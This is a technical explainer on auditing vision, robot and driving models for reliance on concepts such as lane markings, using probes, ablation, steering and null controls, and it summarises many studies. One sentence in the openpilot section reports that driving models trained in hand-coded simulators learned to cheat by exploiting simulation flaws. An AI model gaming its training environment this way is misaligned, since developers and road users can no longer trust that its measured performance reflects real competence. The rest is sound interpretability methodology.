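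AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the images. If ablation lowers every patient's score by 0.1, AUROC doesn't change. But if doctors follow up scores above 0.5, patients who had scored between 0.5 and 0.6 no longer get a follow-up. When a model is used with a fixed threshold, auditors should therefore also report decisions at that threshold.

For a continuous output such as a steering angle, the average size of the change in degrees is more informative than a count of changed decisions. Classifiers also have continuous outputs, but an effect can look much smaller in probabilities than in raw scores. If ablation lowers a class's raw score substantially, from 8 to 5, the probability after a sigmoid falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9933. Kumar and Ahuja therefore measure both.

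They also show that the top class may match the model's even when the probabilities are very different. In one experiment, they kept the correct directions from the model's last layer but gave them random importances. The top class still matched the model's for 97.5% of images, but matching the model's probabilities would have required moving 86% of the total probability between classes.

#### Opposite changes in subgroups

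An average can hide a large effect if ablation helps one group and harms another. Suppose a diagnostic model is 90% accurate for both men and women, and ablating the concept of sex raises its accuracy to 94% for women and lowers it to 86% for men. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is still 90%.

For continuous scores, ablation tends to shift images with and without the concept in opposite directions. If a linear output is on average 0.4 higher for men, and the images include equal numbers of men and women, ablating along the difference of means while keeping the overall average lowers men's scores by 0.2 on average and raises women's by the same amount. Because these changes cancel in the overall average, auditors should report results separately for images with and without the concept, and for each correct label within those groups. Separating the labels matters because a model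 could use sex to diagnose a disease in men and to rule it out in women.

### Measuring whole runs

When a model controls a car or a robot, each output affects what the camera sees next. The model may correct a small steering error, or the error may put the car in a position the model can't recover from. Measuring errors on recorded images misses both effects. The auditor needs to apply the ablation at every step of a run, usually in a simulator, and record how the car or robot behaves.

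Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used projection on vision-language-action models while the models performed tasks, as reported in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. The researchers trained a ridge regression probe for each dimension of the movement, such as shifting sideways or closing the gripper. The probes explained 97–98% of the variation in the movements. After the probes' directions were projected out, this figure fell to about zero.

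In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers treated that fall as evidence that the model needs these directions. In the later version, they point out that projection guarantees the fall, and that the real test is how the robot behaves. The runs failed when they applied the projection, so they conclude that the network relies on information in these directions. However, they report neither a success rate for these runs nor a comparison with random directions, so general damage to the activations might explain the failure.

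Even with those controls, the test would show little about what the models rely on in the scene, because the probes predicted the robot's movements, which are the models' own output. In the linear formula, ŵ then points almost the same way as v, so ablation removes the output itself and almost any model would fail the test. To test reliance on a scene concept, the probes would have to predict a property of the scene, such as the position of a bowl.

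In the same study, Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, ablating features that correlated with the robot's movements lowered task success by 14 percentage points. Ablating features associated with concepts such as particular objects left task success at 93%.

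#### Timing, subgroups and chance

The effect of an ablation can depend on when it occurs. In GR00T N1.5, a robot model from Nvidia, ablating features throughout a run lowered average success from 100% to 69.5%. Ablating them only in the early part of the run lowered it to 70.3%, while ablating them only in the middle or late part lowered it to about 86%. Averaging the error over all steps would weight early and late mistakes equally.

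In the robot study, too, an average hides changes in opposite directions. The researchers ablated concept features in the vision-language part of SmolVLA, a smaller model, on four sets of tasks. The success rate changed by −10.7, +6.4, −8.5 and +5.9 percentage points. The simple average is −1.7 points, which would make the features seem to matter little. However, there were only 210 tests in total, so chance may explain some of the differences.

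Success rates alone do not show how a run went wrong. In an experiment with π0.5, Grant and colleagues blended activations recorded during a different task into the model's own. Without blending, the robot completed the instructed task in 34 of 35 runs. Mixing in a quarter of the recorded activations mostly disrupted the behaviour, as the robot completed the instructed task in only 19 runs but followed the movements of the other task in just four. Mixing in half redirected the robot to the other task, whose movements it followed in 34 runs.

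Starting conditions can matter more than the ablation. On one task, π0.5 failed in all 25 runs from one range of random seeds, but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 runs from the two neighbouring ranges. An auditor should therefore run the model with and without ablation from the same starting positions.

Models such as π0.5 also generate each movement from random noise. Grant and colleagues replaced activations in two late layers with recorded ones. The model reproduced the recorded movement exactly when they reused the original noise, but with fresh noise the error was two to four times as large as the movement. Auditors of such models should use the same noise with and without the ablation, or they may mistake a difference in noise for an effect of the ablation.

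### Adding a direction instead of removing it

An auditor can also add a concept's direction to the activations, which is called *steering*. This tests whether the direction can change the output, whereas removing the concept tests whether the output depends on it. For example, *RoboIRS* (2026) describes training a linear classifier to separate successful robot runs from failed ones, then adding the classifier's weight vector to the model's activations during new runs.

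If the output is a linear function of the activations with weights v, adding aŵ to the activations changes the output by a(ŵ·v) for every image. With a = 5, ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), the output rises by 3. It would rise by the same amount even if the activations of real images never varied along ŵ, and then the direction could not explain any difference between the model's decisions.

Redundancy can also make the removal and addition tests give different results. Suppose the output is the larger of two coordinates, and both are 1 when lane markings are present and 0 when they are not. For a road with markings, removing the first coordinate leaves the output at 1 because the second contains the same information, but adding 2 to the first raises the output to 3. The opposite happens when the output is capped at 2 and the relevant coordinate is already 3. Adding more has no effect, but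 removing the concept can lower the output.

Grant and colleagues tested the effect of adding a direction to the model's activations after replacing the robot's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. For each task, they computed the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler, then added it as a single direction in an early layer of π0.5. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction, 2 with the direction for another task, and 139 with the real instruction. This is strong evidence that the direction can supply the goal, but it doesn't show that the model needs this direction when it has a real instruction.

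Failure to steer a model is also only weak evidence that it doesn't rely on the concept. When researchers steered SmolVLA by adding a single direction, the robot never completed the chosen task in 150 runs. It succeeded in 44 of 50 runs when they instead gave each token of the filler text the activation it would have had under the real instruction. The model used the instruction but stored it differently at each token, so averaging over tokens to get a single direction lost the information.

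Steering can push the output in the opposite direction to the one a feature's label suggests. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports the effect of fixing a π0.5 feature labelled as movement in the negative x direction at a high value. The share of steps in the positive x direction rose from 36% to 100%, compared with 22% for random features, and task success fell from 100% to zero. A probe trained on labelled movements showed the same reversal. The auditor therefore has to measure the sign of the effect even when the label is accurate.

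## Checking that the ablation did what it was meant to do

An auditor can draw two wrong conclusions from an ablation, and each needs a different check. The output may stay the same even though the model relies on the concept, because the concept survived somewhere in the activations. The output may also change even though the model never used the concept, because the ablation damaged something else.

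### A false "not used"

#### The refit check

After the ablation, the auditor trains a new probe on the altered activations, using the same settings as before, and tests it on fresh images. If the new probe is as accurate as the original, the concept is still there in linear form, and the auditor can't conclude anything from an unchanged output about whether the model relies on the concept.

Jiang ran this refit check on sequence models, not vision models. Five small architectures, including a transformer and Mamba, learned three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones (parity), combining reorderings of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Training each architecture on each task with four random seeds gave 60 runs. In 58 of them, after Jiang removed one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

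Jiang then used INLP to remove many directions from two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity. Pythia-160M lost 71% of its accuracy above chance, and Mamba-130M lost 89%. Removing random subspaces, also of up to 256 dimensions, reduced accuracy above chance by less than 3%. Removing a single probe direction had lowered Pythia's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points in any layer, so an auditor who stopped there could have concluded that Pythia hardly used the information. Even INLP didn't remove all of the information, since new probes still reached 54% accuracy in Pythia and 64% in Mamba, where guessing gives 50%. The models' accuracy losses also varied a lot between seeds.

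LEACE proves that removing one direction can hide a two-class concept from every linear probe, provided the removal makes the class means equal. Projecting out the difference of means does this. Jiang instead removed the direction of a classifier's weights, which may leave the means unequal, so these results don't contradict the theorem. In the example where a layer stores y twice, as h = (y, y), removing the weight direction (1, 0) leaves (0, y), from which a new probe recovers y, whereas removing the difference of means leaves (0, 0). Parity has two classes, so removing a single direction would have been enough on the data used to compute it. Bracket depth has 11 levels in these tests and could require removing ten directions.

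The refit check is still worth running after LEACE, but only on fresh images, because a linear probe is guaranteed to fail on the images used to fit the eraser. The auditor should also train a small neural network on the altered activations, since a nonlinear signal may remain, as it did for sex in the chest X-rays. Repeating the check in later layers shows whether the concept has returned, either through other tokens or because the network has rebuilt it in linear form.

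If new probes fail after the ablation and the model's output doesn't change, the evidence that the model doesn't rely on the concept is much stronger. In one of Jiang's small Mamba models, removing 23 directions reduced the new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, but the model solved the task as well as before.

#### Ablating in the wrong place

The probe and the ablation must act on the same activations, which is easy to get wrong in code. A Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the stream after the block is their sum. An auditor who records only the second part gets the stream from one block too early. Jiang found that the stream with and without the block's output differed by 31% in relative size in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. In Pythia, the standard software records the last layer's activations after a final normalization,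 while an ablation usually changes them before it. To catch such errors, the auditor can record the activations at the probe's location again after the ablation and confirm that their component along the concept direction is constant.

Testing ablation only at the layer where a probe works best can miss a large effect. On the bracket task, the best probe for Mamba-130M was in the last layer, where removing its direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Four layers earlier, the same kind of ablation lowered it by 46 points. In Pythia-160M, the largest drop also came four layers before the best probe. Jiang removed only single directions in this comparison, so the drops do not measure how much the models rely on bracket depth.

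When several layers tie for the best probe, the effect of choosing one arbitrarily can look like variation between models. In the small Mamba models, the software chose one of two layers depending on the seed. Ablation reduced relative accuracy by 0.12–0.14 in one layer and not at all in the other. To address this, Jiang takes the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the best.

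#### Mistaking a small effect for none

A statistically insignificant change may only mean that the test used too few images. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) applies a stricter rule to MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. Kousar and Zia ablated whole blocks and compared the damage with that of random disturbances. They treated the difference as zero only if its 90% confidence interval lay within 0.10 percentage points of zero, a margin they had fixed before the main runs. An auditor of a driving model could likewise decide beforehand what change in steering angle would matter, and report the concept as "not used" only if the confidence interval excludes a change that large.

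Accuracy can also fail to show that a feature contributes to a prediction. Given the start of a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the language model GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "Mary" as the recipient. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found that, on similar sentences, the right name's raw score exceeded the wrong one's by 3.7 on average. Ablating a feature that responds to a particular name reduced that lead by 0.7. But the model preferred the right name in 98% of sentences even after Munigety ablated fifteen such features at once. These features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the rest of the layer may contain the same information.

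#### Removing the probe's signal but not the model's

A fall in the original probe's score is not evidence that the ablation affected anything the model uses. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features of the language model Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score for toxic text, and which contributed to the model's next token (a word or part of one). They then ablated features that appeared in only one trace and features that appeared in both.

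| Features ablated | Toxicity score | Next token changed, % of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0 |
| Only in the next token's trace | 101.8 | 100 |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38 |

So the parts of the network that drive a probe can differ from those that drive the output. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the probe's trace lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of prompts.

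The toxicity result doesn't show that Gemma ignores toxicity. Palit and colleagues selected the probe-only features partly because they were missing from the next token's trace, so ablating them was already less likely to change that token. They also counted only changes in the most likely token, so they may have missed shifts in its probability. And the output often changed when they ablated the features in both traces, which an auditor who removed only the probe-only features would have missed.

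#### Later layers that compensate

In language models, later layers often offset part of the damage from an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that this compensation made the total effect of ablations much smaller. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that a few neurons could often account for most of the compensation in a layer, while many others made small changes that partly cancelled out.

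In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) suggest that some later units already oppose the signal during normal operation, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. In this explanation, nothing switches on after the ablation. They tested it on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 working against it and 16 reinforcing it. They had chosen units clearly linked to words for truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other units.

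This kind of compensation doesn't necessarily make an audit wrong. Suppose one unit adds s to the output and a later unit subtracts 0.6s. Removing s before both units changes the output by 0.4s, which is the model's net dependence on it. The auditor would underestimate the first unit's contribution but not the net effect on the output.

A backup route is a more serious problem. If the model reads lane markings from one layer but can also get them from another, ablating either layer alone may change nothing. The remedy is to remove the concept from all the relevant places at once. Kousar and Zia found an effect of this kind with whole blocks of MambaVision. Removing all blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Random disturbances of the same size compounded much less. Nobody in these studies tested whether concept directions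 in image models behave the same way.

Removing the concept gradually can help distinguish the two cases. Adapting the approach of Ahmad and colleagues to a concept direction ŵ gives

h(λ) = h − (1 − λ)((h − μ)·ŵ)ŵ,

where μ is the midpoint between the class means. The activation is unchanged at λ = 1 and ablated at λ = 0. At λ = −1, its component along ŵ is as far from the midpoint as before, but on the other side. If the output changes steadily with λ, standing opposition is a plausible explanation for a small effect. An output that stays level and then changes abruptly suggests a backup or a threshold. In the language models, straight lines fitted to the values 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 well, but the responses levelled off once the researchers pushed the signal beyond −1.

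### A false "used"

Removing almost anything from a network can change its output. An auditor therefore needs to compare the concept ablation with *nulls*, which are ablations or other disturbances that resemble it but do not target the concept. If k of N nulls have an effect at least as large as the concept ablation's, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). With 500 nulls, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

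#### Nulls of the same size

Deleting random subspaces with the same number of dimensions shows how much damage comes from removing that many. This control matters most for large erasures. When Jiang deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions in the small transformer trained on brackets, the model lost 0.93 of its relative accuracy, but it lost 0.59 when 100 random dimensions were deleted. With 32 dimensions, the losses were 0.83 and 0.04. The smaller deletion gives much clearer evidence that the model needs those particular directions. Jiang therefore compares models at a shared number of dimensions instead of continuing each erasure until the probe fails.

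Random directions can be a weak control, because activations often vary much more along the concept direction, so ablating it changes them more than a random ablation does. Jiang therefore drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, usually within 20%. Ablating these lowered relative accuracy by no more than 0.004 in any of the 32 comparisons. In a wide layer, random draws may contain too few good matches, and the auditor may have to construct matching directions from the layer's main directions of variation.

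For each image, replacing a block's output with its average adds a vector Δ to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of Δ, using the same reordering for all images, and added the result instead. The shuffled vector has the same length as Δ and is added at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

On 50,000 photographs, real and shuffled ablations lowered the accuracy of the smallest MambaVision model by almost the same amount, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions. This contrast is partly because removing a single MambaVision block lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.34 points on average in the smallest model. Still, ranking its blocks by how much accuracy falls when each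 is removed would mostly show which positions in the network are sensitive to disturbance.

An auditor can shuffle the change from a concept ablation, h′ − h, in the same way. This null tests for sensitivity to a change of that size. It complements random projections because it doesn't delete a direction. Different shuffles gave somewhat different results, and Kousar and Zia averaged over ten.

#### Shuffled labels and unrelated tasks

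For a *shuffled-label null*, the auditor randomly shuffles the concept labels among the images many times, and after each shuffle reruns the whole procedure, from fitting the direction to measuring the output. The results show how large an effect the procedure can produce from chance patterns in the examples. With the difference of means, directions from shuffled labels tend to point where activations vary most, so this is a stricter comparison than purely random directions. For INLP, the auditor should delete as many directions as in the real test, because probes trained on shuffled labels would soon trigger the usual stopping rule.

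Shuffling all the concept labels together breaks their link with everything, including any confound, so an effect can exceed this null even if it comes entirely from the confound. Shuffling the labels separately within each task class keeps the correlation between concept and task. For example, if 70% of patients with a disease and 40% of those without it are over 60, the shuffled labels have the same proportions. Directions fitted to these labels will contain some of the disease signal. If ablating these directions does as much harm as ablating the age direction, the harm may come from removing signs of the disease.

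The auditor can also test for general damage with an unrelated task. After erasing the concept of lane markings from a driving model, for example, they could check whether it still detects pedestrians as well as before. If it doesn't, the ablation has removed more than lane markings. Lovering and Pavlick could see from such a check that further rounds of deletion were damaging information about the other attributes of their synthetic shapes. The control task should be about as hard as the main one, because a model may still do well on an easy task after damage that would make it fail a hard one.

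#### Probes that pick up correlated features

A probe can use features of the main task even when it could detect the concept without them. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved this for max-margin classifiers, which use the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Unpenalized logistic regression approaches the same boundary when a linear boundary can separate the examples perfectly.

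To illustrate the result, suppose four examples each have two coordinates, the first for the concept and the second for the task. The positives are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates them, with the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But the weights (1, 1)/√2 put all four at a distance of 1.41, so the classifier gives the two coordinates equal weight. As in the example with lane markings and brightness, a model that used only the second coordinate would depend on the concept after ablation along these weights.

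Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on text classifiers. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifier gained nothing from using the concept, and then applied INLP with the classifier frozen. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the examples used to fit INLP. In a synthetic task, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25% partway through the erasure. They conclude that amnesic probing can falsely indicate that a model uses a concept.

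Their main remedy is to test the erasure method on a clean classifier. For an image encoder, an auditor could train a new last layer using only images of roads with lane markings, then apply the ablation planned for the real audit. Any drop in performance shows how much harm the ablation can do to a classifier that had no reason to use differences in lane markings.

They also propose a score that doesn't require ablation. It uses the examples that go against the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation words:

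ψ = |1 − A/A*|,

where A is the classifier's accuracy on these examples and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier. If A is 72% and A* is 90%, ψ is 0.2. A high score supports the view that the model uses the correlation, although other differences between the two classifiers could contribute.

Ablating the difference of means instead solves part of the problem. In the four-example case, that direction is (4, 0), which has no component along the task coordinate. This method works only if the examples are balanced across task labels, which is one reason for medical audits to match patients on age and sex.

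#### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also activate parts of the network that real inputs leave inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these *hidden pathways*. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate them with a network with three hidden units and output weights (0, 2, 1). The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

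A small change to their example shows how this could make an ablation's result misleading. Let h = (c, 0, t), where c is the concept and t the task signal. The output is t, so the model doesn't use c. Ablating along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (c/2, −c/2, t). The output becomes t − c because the ablation has moved information from the disconnected first unit into the dormant second one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. They searched inside one feedforward module for a direction that carried the order of the names. They then replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from a sentence with the names swapped. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the module's output. In the residual stream, the reduction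 was 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. They argue that the residual stream is less vulnerable to this effect because all information at that position has to pass through it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion because they think such results reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also show that the check can reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal to the output, but removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves only 20% of the effect. A direction that fails the check is therefore suspect but not necessarily wrong.

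In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and tested ways of detecting them. Measuring how far the altered activation lay from normal ones worked poorly. They did much better by restricting each later unit to its normal range and checking whether the intervention's effect disappeared. This test identified the planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when they pushed individual units outside that range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only in a search that excluded the direction known to carry the information.

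Many of these tests used directions that researchers had optimized to change the output, and this optimization favours dormant pathways. A difference of means is not optimized in this way, and it gives no weight to a unit with the same average in both classes. Classifier weights converted from standardized features are riskier, because the conversion can give a large weight to a unit that barely varies. An auditor can reduce the risk by using the difference of means in the residual stream, then checking whether the effect remains when later units stay within their normal ranges.

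### Which verdict each result permits

The verdicts below apply to the layers and kinds of image tested. "Clean classifier" means one trained without variation in the concept.

| Probes trained after ablation | Effect on the output | Controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe still reads the concept | None | Any | No verdict, because the concept is still available |
| A linear probe still reads the concept | Larger than the nulls | Clean classifier unaffected | The output depends on something along the removed direction, but the role of the concept as a whole is unknown |
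| Linear probes fail, but a neural network succeeds | Within a margin fixed beforehand | No sign of a backup in other layers | The model does not need the linear signal, but may use a nonlinear one |
| Linear probes and neural networks fail | Within a margin fixed beforehand | No sign of a backup in other layers | Good evidence against reliance |
| Linear probes fail | About the same as the nulls | Any | No verdict, because general damage could explain the effect |
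| Linear probes fail | Larger than the nulls | Clean classifier affected about as much | No verdict, because correlated features could explain the effect |
| Linear probes fail | Scores change more than under the nulls, but decisions stay the same | Clean classifier and unrelated tasks unaffected | The concept contributes to the output but does not decide it in these images |
| Linear probes fail | None in single layers, but larger than the nulls when several are ablated together | Clean classifier and unrelated tasks unaffected | Evidence of reliance through more than one route |
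| Linear probes fail | Decisions change more than under the nulls | Clean classifier and unrelated tasks unaffected | Good evidence of reliance |

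## Checking driving models for reliance on lane markings

Snow can cover lane markings, traffic wears them away, and roadworks can leave old lines visible beside new ones. A driving model that depends heavily on markings may leave its lane when they disappear, or follow a line that no longer applies. Human drivers rely on markings too, so reliance isn't a fault in itself. An auditor needs to know how much the steering depends on them, and whether the model can fall back on other cues such as the kerb.

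In older driving systems, one component detected the lane lines and another planned a path from them, so engineers could test the lane detector separately. An *end-to-end* model is a single trained network that turns camera images into a steering command or a planned path. Many such models learn by imitating human drivers. Their developers give them no rule about lane markings, so an auditor has to work out from the model's behaviour or activations whether it uses the markings.

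### Steering without a lane-line rule

openpilot, a driver-assistance system made by the company comma, used detected lane lines in its early years to keep the car in its lane. It followed the model's prediction of where a human would drive only when the lines were unclear. According to Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, comma first released a model that steered well without being told to stay between the lines in March 2021, as an option. This became the default in July 2022. Schäfer, who heads comma's autonomy team, writes that openpilot was never trained to stay between lane lines or follow any particular rules.

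That doesn't show that the model ignores lane lines. Human drivers usually stay between them, so a model that predicts human driving can learn to use them without any instruction to do so. The training method makes this more likely. A model that only copies recorded driving tends to drift out of its lane, because it doesn't learn how to recover from small errors. To prevent this, comma trains its models in a simulator that pushes the car off the human's path, so that they learn to steer back. Steering back requires estimating from the images how far the car has moved sideways, and lane markings are an obvious cue.

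Other cues may exist only in the simulator. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (comma, 2026) report that models trained in comma's hand-coded simulators learned to cheat by exploiting flaws in the simulation. These simulators distorted real video to show the view from a displaced car, so a model could infer from the distortion how far the car had moved. For version 0.11, comma instead trained the driving model on video generated by a neural network.

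openpilot 0.11 also includes a vision network that comma trains to predict lane lines and road edges, although the system uses these predictions only for display. A probe on this network would almost certainly detect lane lines, because predicting them is part of its training. The probe's accuracy would not show whether the steering depends on them.

### Changing the image

NVIDIA's PilotNet, an early end-to-end model, turned a single camera image into a steering command. In road tests, it could keep its lane with or without markings. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of the image that controlled its steering. They made one map per convolutional layer by averaging the layer's activations at each position. Starting with the last layer's map, they enlarged it to match the map below, multiplied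 the two, and repeated this with the product down to the first layer. The final map highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. On roads without markings, it highlighted parked cars or the grass at the roadside.

To check these maps, Bojarski and colleagues took 200 images, added a margin of 30 pixels around the highlighted regions, and shifted those regions sideways while leaving the rest in place. The steering changed in proportion to the shift, by almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect, although it also created unnatural seams. The highlighted regions therefore contained most of the information that PilotNet used to steer. But they included road edges and vehicles as well as lane markings, so the test can't show how much the markings contributed.

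Newer image editors can remove a single object and fill the gap with plausible background, a technique called inpainting. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, applied it to 210 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. They removed detected objects one at a time, producing 3,062 pairs of images, and ran Alpamayo 1, a model that predicts the car's path, on both images in each pair. Because Alpamayo samples several possible paths, they compared the average paths:

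AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ′ − p̄ₜ‖,

where p̄ₜ is the average predicted position at step t for the original image, p̄ₜ′ is the same for the edited image, and T is the number of steps. This *average deviation* is measured in metres. A companion measure, the final deviation, uses only the last position.

Removing a red traffic light changed the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. However, the ranking of objects within a scene was unstable, with only 39.7% of the top three staying there across three random seeds. Larger objects also tended to have larger effects, and in one scene the most influential object was supposedly a tennis racket. Some of the measured change in path may therefore come from random sampling or the size of the edit. An auditor could estimate both effects by rerunning the unedited image with new seeds and inpainting same-sized patches of empty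 road.

A large change isn't necessarily harmful, either. For 49.3% of the objects, removal brought the model's best path closer to the path the human drove. Panda and colleagues also blanked out every camera except the front one, so the results may not apply to normal driving. Their method relies on an object detector that finds things like cars and pedestrians, and they didn't test lane markings. Markings are harder to remove cleanly because they run along most of the visible road, so the editor has to redraw much of its surface.

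Image edits can also replace one thing with another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) changed green traffic lights to red in images for a planner with one front camera. In one example, the planner changed its plan from continuing to stopping. This planner also receives four seconds of the car's past motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. The researchers kept both the same, so only the edit could have changed the plan.

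They also measured how much each input affected the planner's internal features, by running 9,000 images with different combinations of instructions and past motion. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. The instruction and past motion alone explained the remaining two-thirds. Recent motion can reveal which way the road bends, so on recorded images a model may appear not to need lane markings when it is continuing the human driver's turn.

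### Looking inside driving models

#### Probes for objects and positions

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, trained linear probes on five small models that answer questions about images, one of them in two versions. They used the driving simulator CARLA to render images identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was ahead or which of a truck's indicators was on. They tested most of the probes on images from a simulated town not used for training, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising the street.

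The method of combining the image patches made a large difference for concepts that depend on left and right. Averaging all the patches left probes in the vision encoders barely able to tell which of the truck's indicators was on. Averaging the left and right parts of the image separately, and giving the probe both averages, raised its accuracy at 5 metres to about 85% in the model Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL, where 0% is guessing. A probe for the car's position in its lane would also need to keep left and right apart. Probe accuracy fell with distance, even for the presence of a pedestrian, so thin lane markings far ahead may be hard to detect.

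The models didn't always use information that the probes could detect. In InternVL3.5, a probe on the last layer identified the truck's indicator with 99.9% accuracy at 5 metres, but the model's answers were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

Theodoridis and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the activations and prompted the models to describe the scene. In DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, adding the direction for the side of the road changed the pedestrian's described position in all 45 valid cases. Adding the direction for the number of pedestrians changed the description in only 3 of 38, although probes could read the number well. The researchers counted a case as a success if adding the direction at any of five strengths worked, which makes success easier. The outputs were descriptions, so these results don't show how adding the directions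 would affect a car's steering.

#### Directions in driving policies

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose or predict vehicle movements from vehicle positions and maps, not camera images. One model imitated human drivers, another learned by trial and error in a simulator, and a third, SMART, predicted the movements of several vehicles at once.

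The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid. They trained probes to read which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, and further probes to read the car's own planned position. To test whether the two were connected, they changed the other vehicle's activation g:

g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σₛ wₛ,

where wₛ is the probe's weight vector for the chosen square at future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength. Sometimes they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and sometimes they corrected a wrong prediction.

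The car's decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating model, 37 of 58 for the model trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART. This suggests that predictions about other vehicles can affect the plan. But a probe decoded the plan, so these counts don't measure changes in how the car drove. The test also added information, so it doesn't show how well the models would plan without that information.

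In a separate experiment, Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles from simulated drives. With no other traffic, the car left the road more often, although driving should have been easier. Models trained on more data were less affected. The models had apparently come to depend on other vehicles, even where no interaction with them was needed. An audit of lane markings therefore has to control for traffic as well as for the road edge.

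#### Suppressing learned features

Several studies use sparse autoencoders to break a driving model's activations into features. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, trained them on planners that score many candidate paths and choose the best. In GTRS, one of these planners, they found a group of features that responded to intersections and lane markings, and a single feature for yellow markings at left turns. In one scene, this single feature was strongly active and lowered the score for driving straight. They interpret this as a sign that a left turn was possible, though going straight scored higher.

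They then set three other features to zero throughout the evaluation. The planner's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. Its score for keeping to the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, but its score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the planner had become more cautious.

Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features because they influenced many of the planner's outputs, but did not identify what the features represent. They also did not report the effect of suppressing three comparable features chosen at random. The experiment shows that changing features can change driving, but not that lane markings affect it. Testing that would require suppressing the features for lane markings and measuring lane keeping.

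A feature can respond to something in the image without having the expected effect on the output. Gagvani and colleagues selected the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, then amplified each one. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, and the size of the change was only weakly correlated with how strongly the feature had responded (0.17). They found no feature specific to lane markings. Their tests also used recorded scenes, so the planner's actions never affected its later input.

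Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, studied models that predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. They tested whether the models' activations contained relations such as which lane a car is in. They also grouped related features into blocks and removed one block associated with roads. In a simulated scene where the car would otherwise have hit a truck, removing the block made the car slow down and take a different path, which avoided the collision with all three random seeds.

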